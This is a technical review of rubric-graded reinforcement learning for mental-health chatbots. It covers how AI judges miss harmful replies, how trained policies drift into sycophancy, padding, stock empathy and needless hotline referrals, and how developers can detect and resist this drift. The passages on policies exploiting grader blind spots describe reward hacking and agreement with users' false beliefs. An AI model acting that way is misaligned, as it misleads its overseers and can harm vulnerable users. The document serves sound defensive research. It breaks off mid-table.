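Most of the nine model judges gave higher ratings than the professionals, and they often gave model-written answers perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual consistency. More troublingly, all nine gave every answer the lowest possible score for toxicity, which covered harmful, stigmatising or dismissive language, even when professionals had flagged the answer as harmful. On a scale where 5 is worst, the professionals gave the forum therapists' answers an average toxicity score of 2.56 and the language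 models' answers averages between 1.36 and 1.78.

If a judge is equally generous to every reply, GRPO cancels the effect. But it also cancels a toxicity score that is the same for every reply, so nothing would discourage the policy from writing something dismissive or harmful. The judges were also asked to identify the offending sentences, and most found none of the toxic or factually wrong sentences that at least two professionals had marked.

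The professionals agreed with each other unusually well for this kind of work (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement), so noise in the human ratings can't easily explain the gap. The paper's finding about rankings is weaker. Every model judge rated Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4 for overall quality, while the professionals rated it below, but their averages were nearly tied, at 3.26 for Gemini and 3.28 for GPT-4.

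More specific instructions did not bring the models close to the experts. Ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions to provoke particular faults, such as speculating about symptoms, sounding apathetic or relying on unsupported assumptions. Five others judged whether nine models' answers had the targeted fault. Eight model judges then made the same judgement after receiving a definition and an example of each fault. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an F1 score of 0.50, where 1 would mean finding every fault without a false alarm, and GPT-5 reached 0.49. Today's graders are probably better, though the study can't show by how much.

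*CounselBench* shows that model judges miss things that professionals notice, but it doesn't show why. Warm wording may have led the judges to overlook them, or the judges may apply the same criteria for a good reply as the models that wrote the answers. Testing the effect of tone would require pairs of answers with the same content but different degrees of warmth.

In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the ability to tell a better counselling reply from a worse one in the same conversation, which is closer to what GRPO requires. They used 118 cases of cognitive behavioural therapy, some of them synthetic, with six sessions each. They treated the counsellor's original reply as the better one and had language models write the worse ones, each with a subtle fault based on 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported. They removed replies of extreme length, so a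 simple preference for long replies can't explain much. Three licensed practitioners checked 200 pairs and preferred the counsellor's reply in 86%, 92% and 94% of them.

The test covered nine preference reward models and seven language models acting as judges. They chose the counsellor's reply from two replies 65.1% to 86.5% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and from five replies 39.5% to 73.4% of the time (guessing would give 20%). GPT-4o-mini, the weak grader in the medical experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, scored 83.7% with two replies and 62.7% with five.

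Zhou and colleagues read the lower scores with five replies as a sign that pairwise comparisons overstate how reliable these models are. But much of the drop is expected because the judge has to get four comparisons right instead of one. A judge that gets each comparison right 83.7% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right only 49% of the time, and GPT-4o-mini did better than that. Pairwise scores can still overstate reliability in practice, because a training group contains many replies and a grader has many chances to favour the wrong one.

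Asking the judges to reason step by step before choosing didn't help. It lowered GPT-4o-mini's score with five replies to 57.8%, while giving it relevant reference material on cognitive behavioural therapy raised the score to 65.8%. But the judges chose by overall preference, and a grader given a clinician's specific criteria might do better or worse.

The models did worse at spotting the kind of fault that agreeing with a user can cause. In comparisons between two replies, six of the strongest models averaged 85.8% on misbehaviour by the therapist, such as judging or devaluing the client, and 79.4% on lasting harm, such as growing problems or loss of hope. Agreeing with the man that his wife is better off not knowing is a fault of the second kind, because it sounds considerate at the time and the harm comes weeks later.

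### When agreement does harm

*PRMB* has no category for a therapist who agrees too readily. Its 21 fault categories come from client complaints, and people seldom complain that someone took their side. Two of the categories are unpleasant feelings during therapy and negative thoughts that therapy stirred up, but a good therapist sometimes causes both by questioning a client's belief. A grader trained only on such complaints might come to prefer replies that never challenge anyone.

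In the best-known case of a chatbot becoming too agreeable, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had made the model flatter users and go along with what they said. OpenAI said the reward for that update came partly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People tend to approve of replies that agree with them, so training on their approval produced more agreement. This case is poor evidence about rubric graders, which don't use such ratings, and if anything it supports letting clinicians define the reward. But a rubric grader can cause the same problem if it also scores agreeable replies higher, and Wang and colleagues list sycophancy among the biases that earlier studies found in model judges.

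This could happen under a reasonable rubric when a user has delusions. Suppose a woman writes that her neighbours are sending her messages through the television, and the rubric contains the criterion "validates the person's feelings". In one reply, the chatbot says that this sounds frightening but that it doesn't think the television is sending messages, and asks whether someone she trusts could be with her tonight. In another, it says that she is right to be on her guard and should trust what she is noticing. Both replies meet the criterion, but if the grader finds the second more validating because it doesn't disagree with her, training will move the policy towards confirming the delusion. A clinician can partly prevent this by asking for a reply that acknowledges the fear without endorsing the belief, provided the grader can tell acknowledgement from endorsement.

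These experiments don't show how reliably graders can separate warmth from agreement with a false belief. CHERRL had no bonus for agreement, and neither *CounselBench* nor *PRMB* measures agreement separately. Transluce's simulated conversations with users experiencing psychosis or mania test how chatbots reply, not how a training grader would score those replies. A direct test could use pairs of equally warm replies that differ only in whether they confirm the false belief, and count how often the grader scores the confirming reply higher.

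Quarrels are even harder to grade. A grader can use general knowledge to reject the claim that televisions send personal messages, but not to check whether a user's husband really "never listens". It has only the same one-sided account as the policy, and a stronger grader would have no more information about what the husband said. The clinician can still write a criterion that rewards asking about his side of the quarrel, or one that penalises judging someone who isn't there.

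## Detecting the drift during training

A policy can learn to offer needless referrals, stock empathy or harmful agreement while its training curve looks healthy, because the curve plots only the proxy score. To detect these habits, a developer needs a measurement that doesn't come from the training grader.

In the medical run by Yang and colleagues, the proxy score on the training questions averaged 98.0% between steps 400 and 600. A second run, which left out random criteria at each step, averaged 97.6%, but the reference grader scored its policy about two points higher on new questions. The training score therefore slightly favoured the worse policy. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training grader's score peaked at the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy) or within one evaluation of it. A developer who kept the highest-scoring checkpoint would have chosen one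 from the end of training, even in the runs where quality had peaked halfway through.

### Two graders on the same replies

The most direct check is to have a stronger grader score replies to conversations that the policy never trains on. Yang and colleagues did this every 20 steps with the 1,000 HealthBench-Hard conversations, which share no prompts with the training data. The reference score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and fell to about 28% by step 600, while the proxy score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 points to 44.

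A constant bias can't produce this pattern. If GPT-4o-mini scored every reply 30 points too high, its scores would still rise and fall with the true scores.

The same is true of a grader that makes mistakes at a constant rate. Suppose a reply really meets a share $q$ of its criteria, and the grader overlooks a share $m$ of the met criteria and wrongly credits a share $f$ of the unmet ones. The score is then

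$$S = (1-m)\,q + f\,(1-q) = f + (1-m-f)\,q$$

For any grader better than chance, $m+f$ is below 1, so $S$ rises and falls with $q$. Two graders with different but constant error rates may give different scores, and the gap between those scores may change, but the scores can't move in opposite directions.

Reward hacking breaks this rule because $f$ grows as the policy learns what the training grader wrongly credits. The rule can also break if the reference grader's mistakes change with the policy. For instance, Claude might overlook more content as replies get longer, or mark down a format that the policy has come to prefer. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves alone can't rule this out. They point to the replies, which late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. In their science run, every late reply hit the length limit.

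The formula also assumes that a grader is equally reliable on every kind of criterion. If GPT-4o-mini judges lists well but is poor at detecting whether a reply fits the person, a policy can learn to favor lists over fit, and the two scores will diverge even though neither grader's error rates have changed. A developer would want to detect this divergence too.

Chance could explain a small divergence. The 31.2% is the best of about thirty evaluations in a single run, and the average between steps 400 and 600 was only three points lower. But in the science run, the reference score fell 22 points from its peak, which is far too much for chance to explain.

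*MetaRubric* (2026) reports a similar divergence when the training criteria come from physicians. It trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, with either GPT-4o-mini or the newer GPT-5.4-mini as the grader. The training score rose while the score from a panel of three stronger models fell. This comparison is less controlled because the panel judged different conversations with different grading instructions, so some of the divergence could come from the policy adapting to its training conversations. Scoring the same held-out replies with both the training grader and the panel rules out that explanation.

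Cost limits how often a developer can run the check. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 to 25 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini. Baldo and colleagues' counselling run used 512 replies per training step, and at that rate the cheaper grader would score 10,240 replies in 20 steps. Scoring another 1,000 replies with a grader at 20 times the price would cost about twice as much as scoring all 10,240. Using 200 held-out conversations for the check would add roughly 40% to the grading bill, which is easier to justify.

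Both graders apply the same rubric, so neither score shows whether the rubric omits something important. A few comparisons between responses from the current policy and an earlier checkpoint, judged without the rubric, would check for this.

Splitting the reference score by type of criterion can also reveal drift that doesn't show in the total. At step 600 of Yang and colleagues' medical run, the policy did worst on context awareness, meeting 31.3% of those criteria. A wellbeing policy could similarly lose points on criteria about responding to what the person wrote and gain as many on criteria about referrals, leaving the total unchanged.

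### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues propose measuring the self-internalization gap, which is how much the policy's responses differ with and without the rubric in its context. This check doesn't require a second grader.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and had it write ten replies to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the policy finds each of these replies with the rubric in view and without it:

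$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\Big[\ell(y_{ij}\mid x_i)-\ell(y_{ij}\mid x_i,C_i)\Big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a prompt, $C_i$ is its rubric, $y_{ij}$ is the $j$-th reply the policy writes when given the rubric, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $N$ is 300 and $K$ is 10. $\Delta$ is normally negative because the policy assigns these replies a lower probability without the rubric. A $\Delta$ of −0.30 means that a typical token is about 26% less probable without the rubric, and −0.10 means about 10%. As $\Delta$ approaches zero, the policy's ordinary replies become more like those it writes when given the rubric.

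This works as a measure of quality only if the replies written with the rubric are good, and by the reference panel's standards they were. In the medical run with the weak grader, even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it was given the rubric, while the policy without the rubric never scored above 0.38 during training. A policy moves towards these better replies as it learns to follow the criteria, but presumably stops getting closer or moves away if it learns phrases that merely fool the grader.

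In each of the four main runs, the gap's correlation with the reference score was between 0.91 and 0.97. This is partly because both rise for much of training. The timing of their peaks is stronger evidence that the two are linked. Under the weak graders, the gap stopped closing in mid-training, and in every run its best value came within 100 steps of the highest reference score.

A developer can therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on medical policies of three sizes, all trained with the weak grader. For two of them, the gap was smallest at the same step where the reference score peaked (steps 250 and 200). For the largest, it was smallest 75 steps before the peak. The exact matches were probably partly luck, because the smallest policy's reference score was practically the same at steps 250 and 350. Stopping where the gap was smallest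 lowered the reference score by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45 to 1.81% for stopping where the training score was highest (the underlying scores suggest that these are percentage points). Stopping late therefore lowered the panel's score only slightly in these runs, though it would have done far more harm in the science run by Yang and colleagues.

The calculation requires 3,000 generated replies per checkpoint and two passes to obtain their probabilities, but no calls to an outside model. A developer training its own model has the necessary access to the policy's probabilities.

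The gap can't reveal anything that the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong grader, it kept closing until the end, even though rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model. In a wellbeing chatbot, a bad habit could even narrow the gap. A policy that sees "names a source of human help" in its instructions will probably add a hotline, so a policy that adds one unprompted will match it more closely.

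### Dating the drift from training logs

Neither check identifies the habit that the policy has learned. In the CHERRL experiments, where Wang and colleagues added a known bonus to a clean rubric score, the rule for dating the start of reward hacking includes the habit itself. It combines two quantities:

- the score gap, which is the average training reward minus the average clean score
- the prevalence of the shortcut, which is the share of replies with the rewarded feature among those with a training reward of at least 0.99

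The rule smooths the score gap and the prevalence over five steps and picks the first step at which both pass their thresholds. Since the bonus is worth 0.5, a score gap of 0.10 means that 20% of replies earn it. The researchers tried three thresholds for the gap (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for the prevalence (15, 20, 25 and 30%). The onset is the step picked most often across the twelve combinations, and the range between the earliest and latest steps shows how sharp it was. On HealthBench, all twelve combinations placed the start of the friendly closings in the keyword run between steps 91 and 95. The format habit on the instruction-following tasks spread so gradually that the steps ranged from 301 to 443.

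Requiring both conditions also makes sense outside the laboratory, because a widening gap between two graders doesn't show what went wrong, and a habit that becomes more common may be an improvement. A developer has no clean score or planted feature, but can use a reference score and a list of suspected habits instead. The thresholds would need to change. The gap between real graders doesn't start at zero, so the developer would have to measure how much it has grown since early in training.

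Wang and colleagues also built an agent to find the onset without being told the clean score or the planted feature. It receives the training log, which contains each step's prompts, replies, rubrics and training scores. The agent, a language model that can run its own analyses, compares early replies with late ones, forms a guess about the shortcut, counts how often it occurs and narrows down when it started. The table compares its best version with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that reads three replies at each of sixteen fixed steps:

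| Run | Onset by the rule (range) | Detection agent | Claude Code with Opus | Fixed-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 90 | missed |
| HealthBench, keywords | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 110 | missed |
| Instructions, keywords | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 151 | 169 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 121 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 450 | missed |
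| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 470 | 332 |

The agent was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the gradual format run, and its answers were never more than six steps outside the range. Running the agent once cost about five cents, compared with $1.56 for Claude Code with Opus. The fixed-step monitor missed all three HealthBench runs, which of the six are closest to a wellbeing setting. Friendly closings look harmless in any single reply, so a monitor has to compare replies across training to detect them.

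The agent identified when the change happened more accurately than what the change was. In the HealthBench tone run, for example, it reported padding with meta-commentary when the actual change was friendly closings. A developer would still have to read the replies around the reported step to see what changed.

The test also doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a healthy policy, because the policy had exploited a planted bias in all six runs. The agent worked with complete logs after training had ended, so its ability to detect drift during training wasn't tested either. Knowing afterwards when the drift began is enough to choose an earlier checkpoint, but it doesn't save the computing time spent on the later steps.

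### Counting habits in the replies

Once a developer suspects a particular habit, it is easy to count. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes how the company tracked the growing number of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's answers by plotting how often they appeared. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The cause was a reward signal that accidentally favoured creature metaphors during the training of a "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

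An overall average can hide a habit that is very common in one kind of conversation. OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause. Counting how often the habit appeared in a fixed set of test conversations during training might have exposed the problem sooner.

For a wellbeing chatbot, five counts cover most of the habits described so far:

- **Referrals in low-risk conversations.** Clinicians label the test conversations once, and a search for hotline numbers and phrases such as "speak to a therapist" does the rest. The developer should count referrals in high-risk conversations separately, since a policy could lower the first number by never referring anyone.
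- **Length.** The median number of words is better than the mean, which a few enormous replies can distort.
- **Repeated openings.** This is the share of replies that begin with the most common first word or phrase. It would have caught the "Okay" habit in the counselling run.
- **Questions per reply.** Both extremes are bad. A policy that asks nothing may be lecturing, and one that asks four questions at once is hard to answer.
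- **Similarity across users.** For each reply, a script finds the share of its five-word sequences that also occur in replies to other people. Some overlap is normal, but replies to a grieving widow and a student with exam nerves should have little in common. The number of test conversations has to stay the same, because a larger set contains more chance matches.

These counts require no grader, but they only catch patterns someone thought to count. A language model can look for others. In a parallel counselling run by Baldo and colleagues, GLM 5.2 read 32 replies every five steps, with labels showing which ones training was about to reinforce. It reported only patterns it found in replies to at least two conversations. Even in that run, the "Okay" openings kept spreading until the model wrote a description that explicitly covered them. A tally of first words might have flagged them earlier,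 so the two methods complement each other.

If the policy writes out its reasoning before it replies, the developer can also count habits in that reasoning. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write stories, the share of its reasoning that named the online forum the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%, although the reward model didn't score the reasoning.

Counts don't measure whether a reply is good. For example, referrals in low-risk conversations may rise from 2% to 5% because the policy has learned to suggest counselling to people who would benefit from it. Running the same counts on replies that clinicians wrote to the test conversations gives a rough idea of what is normal.

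### Choosing the checkpoint to keep

Suppose a developer has 300 test conversations, of which clinicians labelled 200 as low-risk and 100 as high-risk. All the figures in this table are invented:

| Measure | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Reference score | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Low-risk conversations with a referral | 6% | 9% | 58% |
| High-risk conversations with a referral | 71% | 90% | 96% |
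| Median length in words | 120 | 150 | 310 |
| Replies with the most common opening | 5% | 8% | 47% |
| Questions per reply | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Five-word sequences shared with other users' replies | 10% | 13% | 41% |

Step 300 has the highest proxy score by a wide margin. Step 200 has the highest reference score, but its lead of only 0.01 means little. If the difference between two checkpoints typically varies by 0.2 from one conversation to the next, the average difference over 300 conversations has a standard error of about 0.012. Step 100 is 0.06 behind on the reference score, which is enough to rule it out.

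Based on the counts, the developer should keep step 200 of the other two checkpoints. At step 300, the policy referred six more high-risk users than at step 200, but also 98 more low-risk users. Its replies had doubled in length, and nearly half now began the same way. The reference score hardly changed, perhaps because the new referrals and explanations met about as many new criteria as the policy stopped meeting elsewhere.

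The ten high-risk conversations without a referral at step 200 still need a clinician's review. If the clinician finds that some of those people needed a referral, it would be better to correct the rubric and resume training from step 200 than to keep the model from step 300, whose extra referrals came mostly from referring everyone.

A slightly later checkpoint may be better, so the developer should run the same measurements between steps 200 and 300. This requires saving checkpoints often, because stock closings spread within 18 steps in one CHERRL run, and checks every 50 steps could miss the whole transition. But the more checkpoints the developer compares, the more likely it is that the best one scored well partly by chance. Before clinicians review the chosen policy, the developer should test it on conversations that weren't used to select it.

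## Using several graders instead of one

A developer who detects the drift knows when to stop training, but the reward is still as easy to exploit. Having several graders score each reply may help, because a phrase would then get full undeserved credit only if more than one grader wrongly rewarded it. How well this works depends on how the developer combines the scores and how often the graders make the same mistake.

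### Ways to combine the verdicts

A developer can combine the graders' verdicts on each criterion before adding up the points, counting a criterion as met if most graders say it is (majority voting) or only if all of them do (unanimity). Alternatively, each grader can score the whole reply, and the developer can take the mean score, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement, such as one standard deviation of the scores.

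Suppose that two lenient graders and the strict one score the replies to the man who lost his job. All three give reply A 0.80. The lenient graders give the template, reply B, 1.00 and the strict one gives it 0.50:

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority on each criterion | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Mean score | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Minimum score | 0.80 | 0.50 |
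| Unanimity on each criterion | 0.80 | 0.50 |

GRPO would still reinforce the template under the first two rules. The other three give the strict grader enough influence to prevent this, but they would give the same influence to a grader that was strict by mistake.

Requiring unanimity particularly penalizes good replies with unusual wording. The chatbot might write, "So on Monday you'll have to decide whether to get dressed for a job you no longer have, just so she won't ask." This acknowledges both the layoff and the secret, but a grader could overlook it because it lacks a phrase like "I'm sorry" or "that must be hard." If each of three graders independently credits this sentence 70% of the time and a conventional acknowledgement 95% of the time, the two earn an average of 3.5 and 4.75 of the 5 points under the mean. Under unanimity, they earn 1.7 and 4.3, so the advantage of conventional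 wording roughly doubles. A developer who adopts unanimity to prevent false credit may therefore get more stock expressions of empathy.

Negative criteria need the opposite treatment. If all three graders have to notice a diagnosis before the reply loses points, there is no penalty when one of them misses it. To be strict throughout, the developer should award points only when all the graders agree, so one grader's objection is enough to withhold the points for avoiding a diagnosis.

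### When graders share their mistakes

Suppose each of three graders wrongly credits 10% of unmet criteria and overlooks 10% of met ones. If their mistakes are independent, all three wrongly credit the same criterion only 0.1³ = 0.1% of the time. But perhaps half of each grader's mistakes have a shared cause, such as a readiness to accept a conditional hotline sentence as a question. Then 5% of unmet criteria fool all three graders at once, and only the remaining mistakes are independent:

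| Rule | False credit, independent | Missed credit, independent | False credit, half shared | Missed credit, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Unanimity of three | 0.1% | 27.1% | 5.0% | 19.2% |

When graders share the same mistakes, requiring all of them to agree prevents little more false credit than a majority vote does, and it still withholds far more deserved credit. Penalizing disagreement doesn't help either, because the graders agree on their shared mistakes.

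These rates are for ordinary replies, but training selects replies that exploit mistakes the graders share. When all sixteen replies in a group miss a criterion, the chance that at least one gets false credit from all three graders is 1.6% if each reply has a 0.1% chance of doing so, and 56% if each has a 5% chance. GRPO reinforces that reply, so the next batch contains more like it and the rate of shared mistakes rises.

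In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) report that two graders from different companies made the same mistake in a preliminary check. One HealthBench criterion passes a reply only if it doesn't ask the user for more information, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-6 Luna both passed a reply that consisted entirely of questions. Claude gave the verdict "met" even though its explanation correctly described the reply as failing.

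### Ensembles of reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles of five preference reward models on summarisation and general assistant tasks. The models in each ensemble differed only in their random seeds. When an ensemble of separately pretrained models picked the best of many candidate summaries, its picks beat the starting model's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 85.3% for the average single reward model. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3%. The separately pretrained ensembles also showed the least reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

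But the ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking. A policy trained for helpfulness against the varied ensemble wrote about half of its answers as lists, compared with only about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All members of the ensemble had learned to overrate the same features, and they were wrong in the same direction outside the range of their training data. The choice of aggregation rule made little difference, though the minimum did worse overall than the mean, the median or the mean minus a standard deviation.

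*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) has a theorem that fits this result. As an ensemble grows, the members' independent errors cancel out, but the policy converges on whatever their average reward favours, including any bias they share.

### How alike are language models' mistakes?

Rubric graders may make similar kinds of mistakes, even though they come from different companies and might seem more varied than five nearly identical reward models. When Mahmoud and colleagues classified mistakes from the medical and science runs, they found that GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the shares of the different kinds of mistake were nearly identical. This suggests that a trick that works on one grader may work on the other, though it doesn't prove that they fail on the same criteria, since each could accept half-met criteria in different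 replies.

Direct measurements of shared mistakes come mostly from tasks with a known answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how two sentences relate logically, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\bar\rho$ between the errors of $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

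$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

Kohli's nine judges had an average correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. In the invented example with half the mistakes shared, the correlation is 0.47, so three graders are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Better models don't necessarily make more independent mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two replies. On a general benchmark, each model was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, slightly less often than the average model (71%).

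The errors of frontier models and smaller open models had a correlation of only 0.07 on the general benchmark. Combining six frontier and five open models raised majority accuracy on the safety data to 71.3%, but on the general benchmark the three frontier models did better by themselves (93.3% versus 91.5%). *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) also supports using varied judges. In all eight cases it examined, replacing two of the most accurate judges with lower-ranked ones improved the panel.

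In rubric grading, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that even a different, cheaper kind of grading model repeated many of the language models' mistakes. A grader can also share mistakes with the policy. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given themselves. This is a reason to choose graders from outside the policy's model family.

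### Why agreement doesn't show that graders are right

The results in *HealthBench-Psych* appear more encouraging, because its three graders ranked the models almost identically. Flathers and colleagues report a Kendall's tau of 0.926 to 0.947 between any two graders, which means that they disagreed about the order of only five to seven of the 190 pairs of models.

However, three graders that all overrated long replies and stock disclaimers could agree just as closely. The clinicians in the study didn't rate the replies, so there was no human ranking to compare with the graders' rankings. Ranking the models was also fairly easy, since their average scores ranged from 0.176 to 0.627. Flathers and colleagues call their evidence on the graders' reliability suggestive.

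Han and Kim tested whether graders that agree more with each other also agree more with human experts. A language model rewrote the criteria on which five graders disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the graders clearly rose, from 0.58 to 0.65 (Krippendorff's alpha), but their agreement with the experts didn't detectably change. The rewriting may have resolved ambiguities differently from how the experts did. On HealthBench, rewriting didn't detectably increase agreement even among the graders.

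The reference panel in the medical experiments is another example. Requiring its three frontier models to agree brought no visible gain in accuracy. Each model agreed with the majority of the other two on 95 to 97% of criteria, but against the medical experts' labels, their unanimous verdict had a macro-F1 of 80.5, slightly below the 80.9 of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three.

### Training a policy with two graders

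Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used an ensemble as the reward in rubric training. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical questions with GRPO for 100 steps. Each grader read the whole rubric and gave the reply one overall rating. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained policies on HealthBench's English conversations:

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.257 |
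| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean, disputed replies dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed replies dropped | 0.364 |

Averaging alone never beat the better of the two graders. The improvement came from dropping replies on which the ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. Dropping a reply means replacing its reward with the average of the others in its group, which makes its advantage zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages it. The confidence weighting gives more weight to a grader that concentrates its probability on one of the possible ratings.

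The best policy also came first when GLM-5.3-Flash, which was not used in training, graded the same replies. The policy scored 0.355, compared with 0.332 for the best policy trained with one grader. This makes it less likely that the policy had merely adapted to GPT-4o-mini.

The size of the benefit is doubtful, though. With the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, Liu and colleagues tried several thresholds on 1,000 of the conversations. Dropping 5% of replies raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273. Such a small change in the threshold seems unlikely to have so large an effect, so chance variation between training runs may explain much of the difference. The runs were also too short to show whether an ensemble delays reward hacking. In the medical run with the weak grader, reward hacking lowered scores only after at least 200 steps.

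In four further two-grader runs, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the disputed cases. In one, a child refused to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the reply to say that nobody should override the refusal, but the reply argued the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated it 4.99 out of 5 and DeepSeek 1.96. Dropping the reply keeps GPT-4o-mini's high rating from rewarding it, but also keeps DeepSeek's low rating from discouraging it. Liu and colleagues warn that dropping disputed replies can discard a safety problem that only one grader noticed. For a wellbeing chatbot, a developer could exempt criteria about suicide risk from this method and count a single grader's objection.

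The second grader did not prevent small declines in scores on emergencies. On the 132 conversations that HealthBench classifies as clear emergencies, the untrained model scored 0.381. All seven trained policies in the comparison scored lower, including the two trained without disputed replies (by 0.028 and 0.034).

### Three cheap graders or one better one?

At the prices that Yang and colleagues list, three graders as cheap as GPT-4o-mini would cost about a seventh as much as Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone. Whether they are good value depends on what else the developer could use. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate graders with the reference panel, several came close to GPT-OSS-120B in medicine:

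| Grader | Agreement | Wrongly credited | Wrongly denied credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5-nano | 89.4% | 7.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |

If three graders as accurate as GPT-4o-mini made independent mistakes, their majority vote would have an accuracy of 92.2%, as good as GPT-OSS-120B. If they shared half their mistakes, the accuracy would be only 89.2%, below that of one call to the small GPT-OSS-20B. Both calculations treat all criteria as equally difficult. So replacing a poor grader is usually a better first step than adding two more like it.

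The most expensive grader isn't obviously worth paying for either. Liu and colleagues spent $4.46 on grading for their best two-grader run, which scored 0.364, and $18.42 for a run graded by GPT-4o alone, which scored 0.335.

A developer could also use two cheap graders and call an expensive one only when they disagree. If the expensive grader costs 20 times as much as a cheap one and 5% of replies are disputed, this would cost 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3 times as much as one cheap grader. But GRPO compares replies within a group, so using a stricter grader for only some of them would distort the comparison. If the expensive grader instead scores every reply in any group with a dispute, it has to score about a third of groups of eight, which raises the total to almost nine times the cost of one cheap grader. It would still not score groups in which both cheap graders accepted the same trick and agreed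 on every other reply.

Before adding a second grader, a developer can test whether it is likely to help. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) recommends checking whether exploits that work on one grader in a panel also work on the others. For a wellbeing chatbot, the developer could collect a few hundred replies that the first grader wrongly credited late in training and count how many the second one also credits. If it credits most of them, it will add little protection, even if it is accurate on ordinary replies.

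## Rewriting the rubric to resist gaming

A rubric that gives points for needless hotline numbers has to be rewritten. Adding a second grader won't help, because both graders would be following it correctly when they award those points. A good way to start is to compare a padded reply with a good one and write criteria that only the good one passes.

### Repairing the layoff rubric

In the layoff example, the clinician could add the criterion "gives crisis numbers with no sign of risk and without asking about it (−5)", which would bring the sum of the absolute weights to 25. Reply A gives no numbers, so it would gain 5 points and score 21/25, or 0.84. Reply B would keep its 20 points from the lenient grader but gain nothing, scoring 20/25, or 0.80. GRPO would then reinforce A, even though the grader is still as lenient on the other criteria.

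This repair is fragile, though. If the lenient grader again mistakes B's conditional sentence for a question, it will count B as having asked, and B will score 25/25. Even if it applies the penalty correctly, the hotline sentence still raises B's score, because it adds 9 points and the penalty removes only 5.

The clinician can make the repair sturdier by rewording the rest of the rubric:

- The criterion about self-harm now requires a direct question, and the grader has to quote it.
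- The compound criterion about the layoff and its concealment becomes two criteria, worth 2 and 3 points.
- A new criterion penalises padding: "offers more than two suggestions (−3)".

The table shows the lenient grader's scores as the changes accumulate, assuming the grader applies both penalties correctly, can't find a question to quote in reply B, and still accepts "hard times" as a mention of the layoff but not of the secret.

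| Rubric | Reply A | Reply B | Reply B without its hotlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
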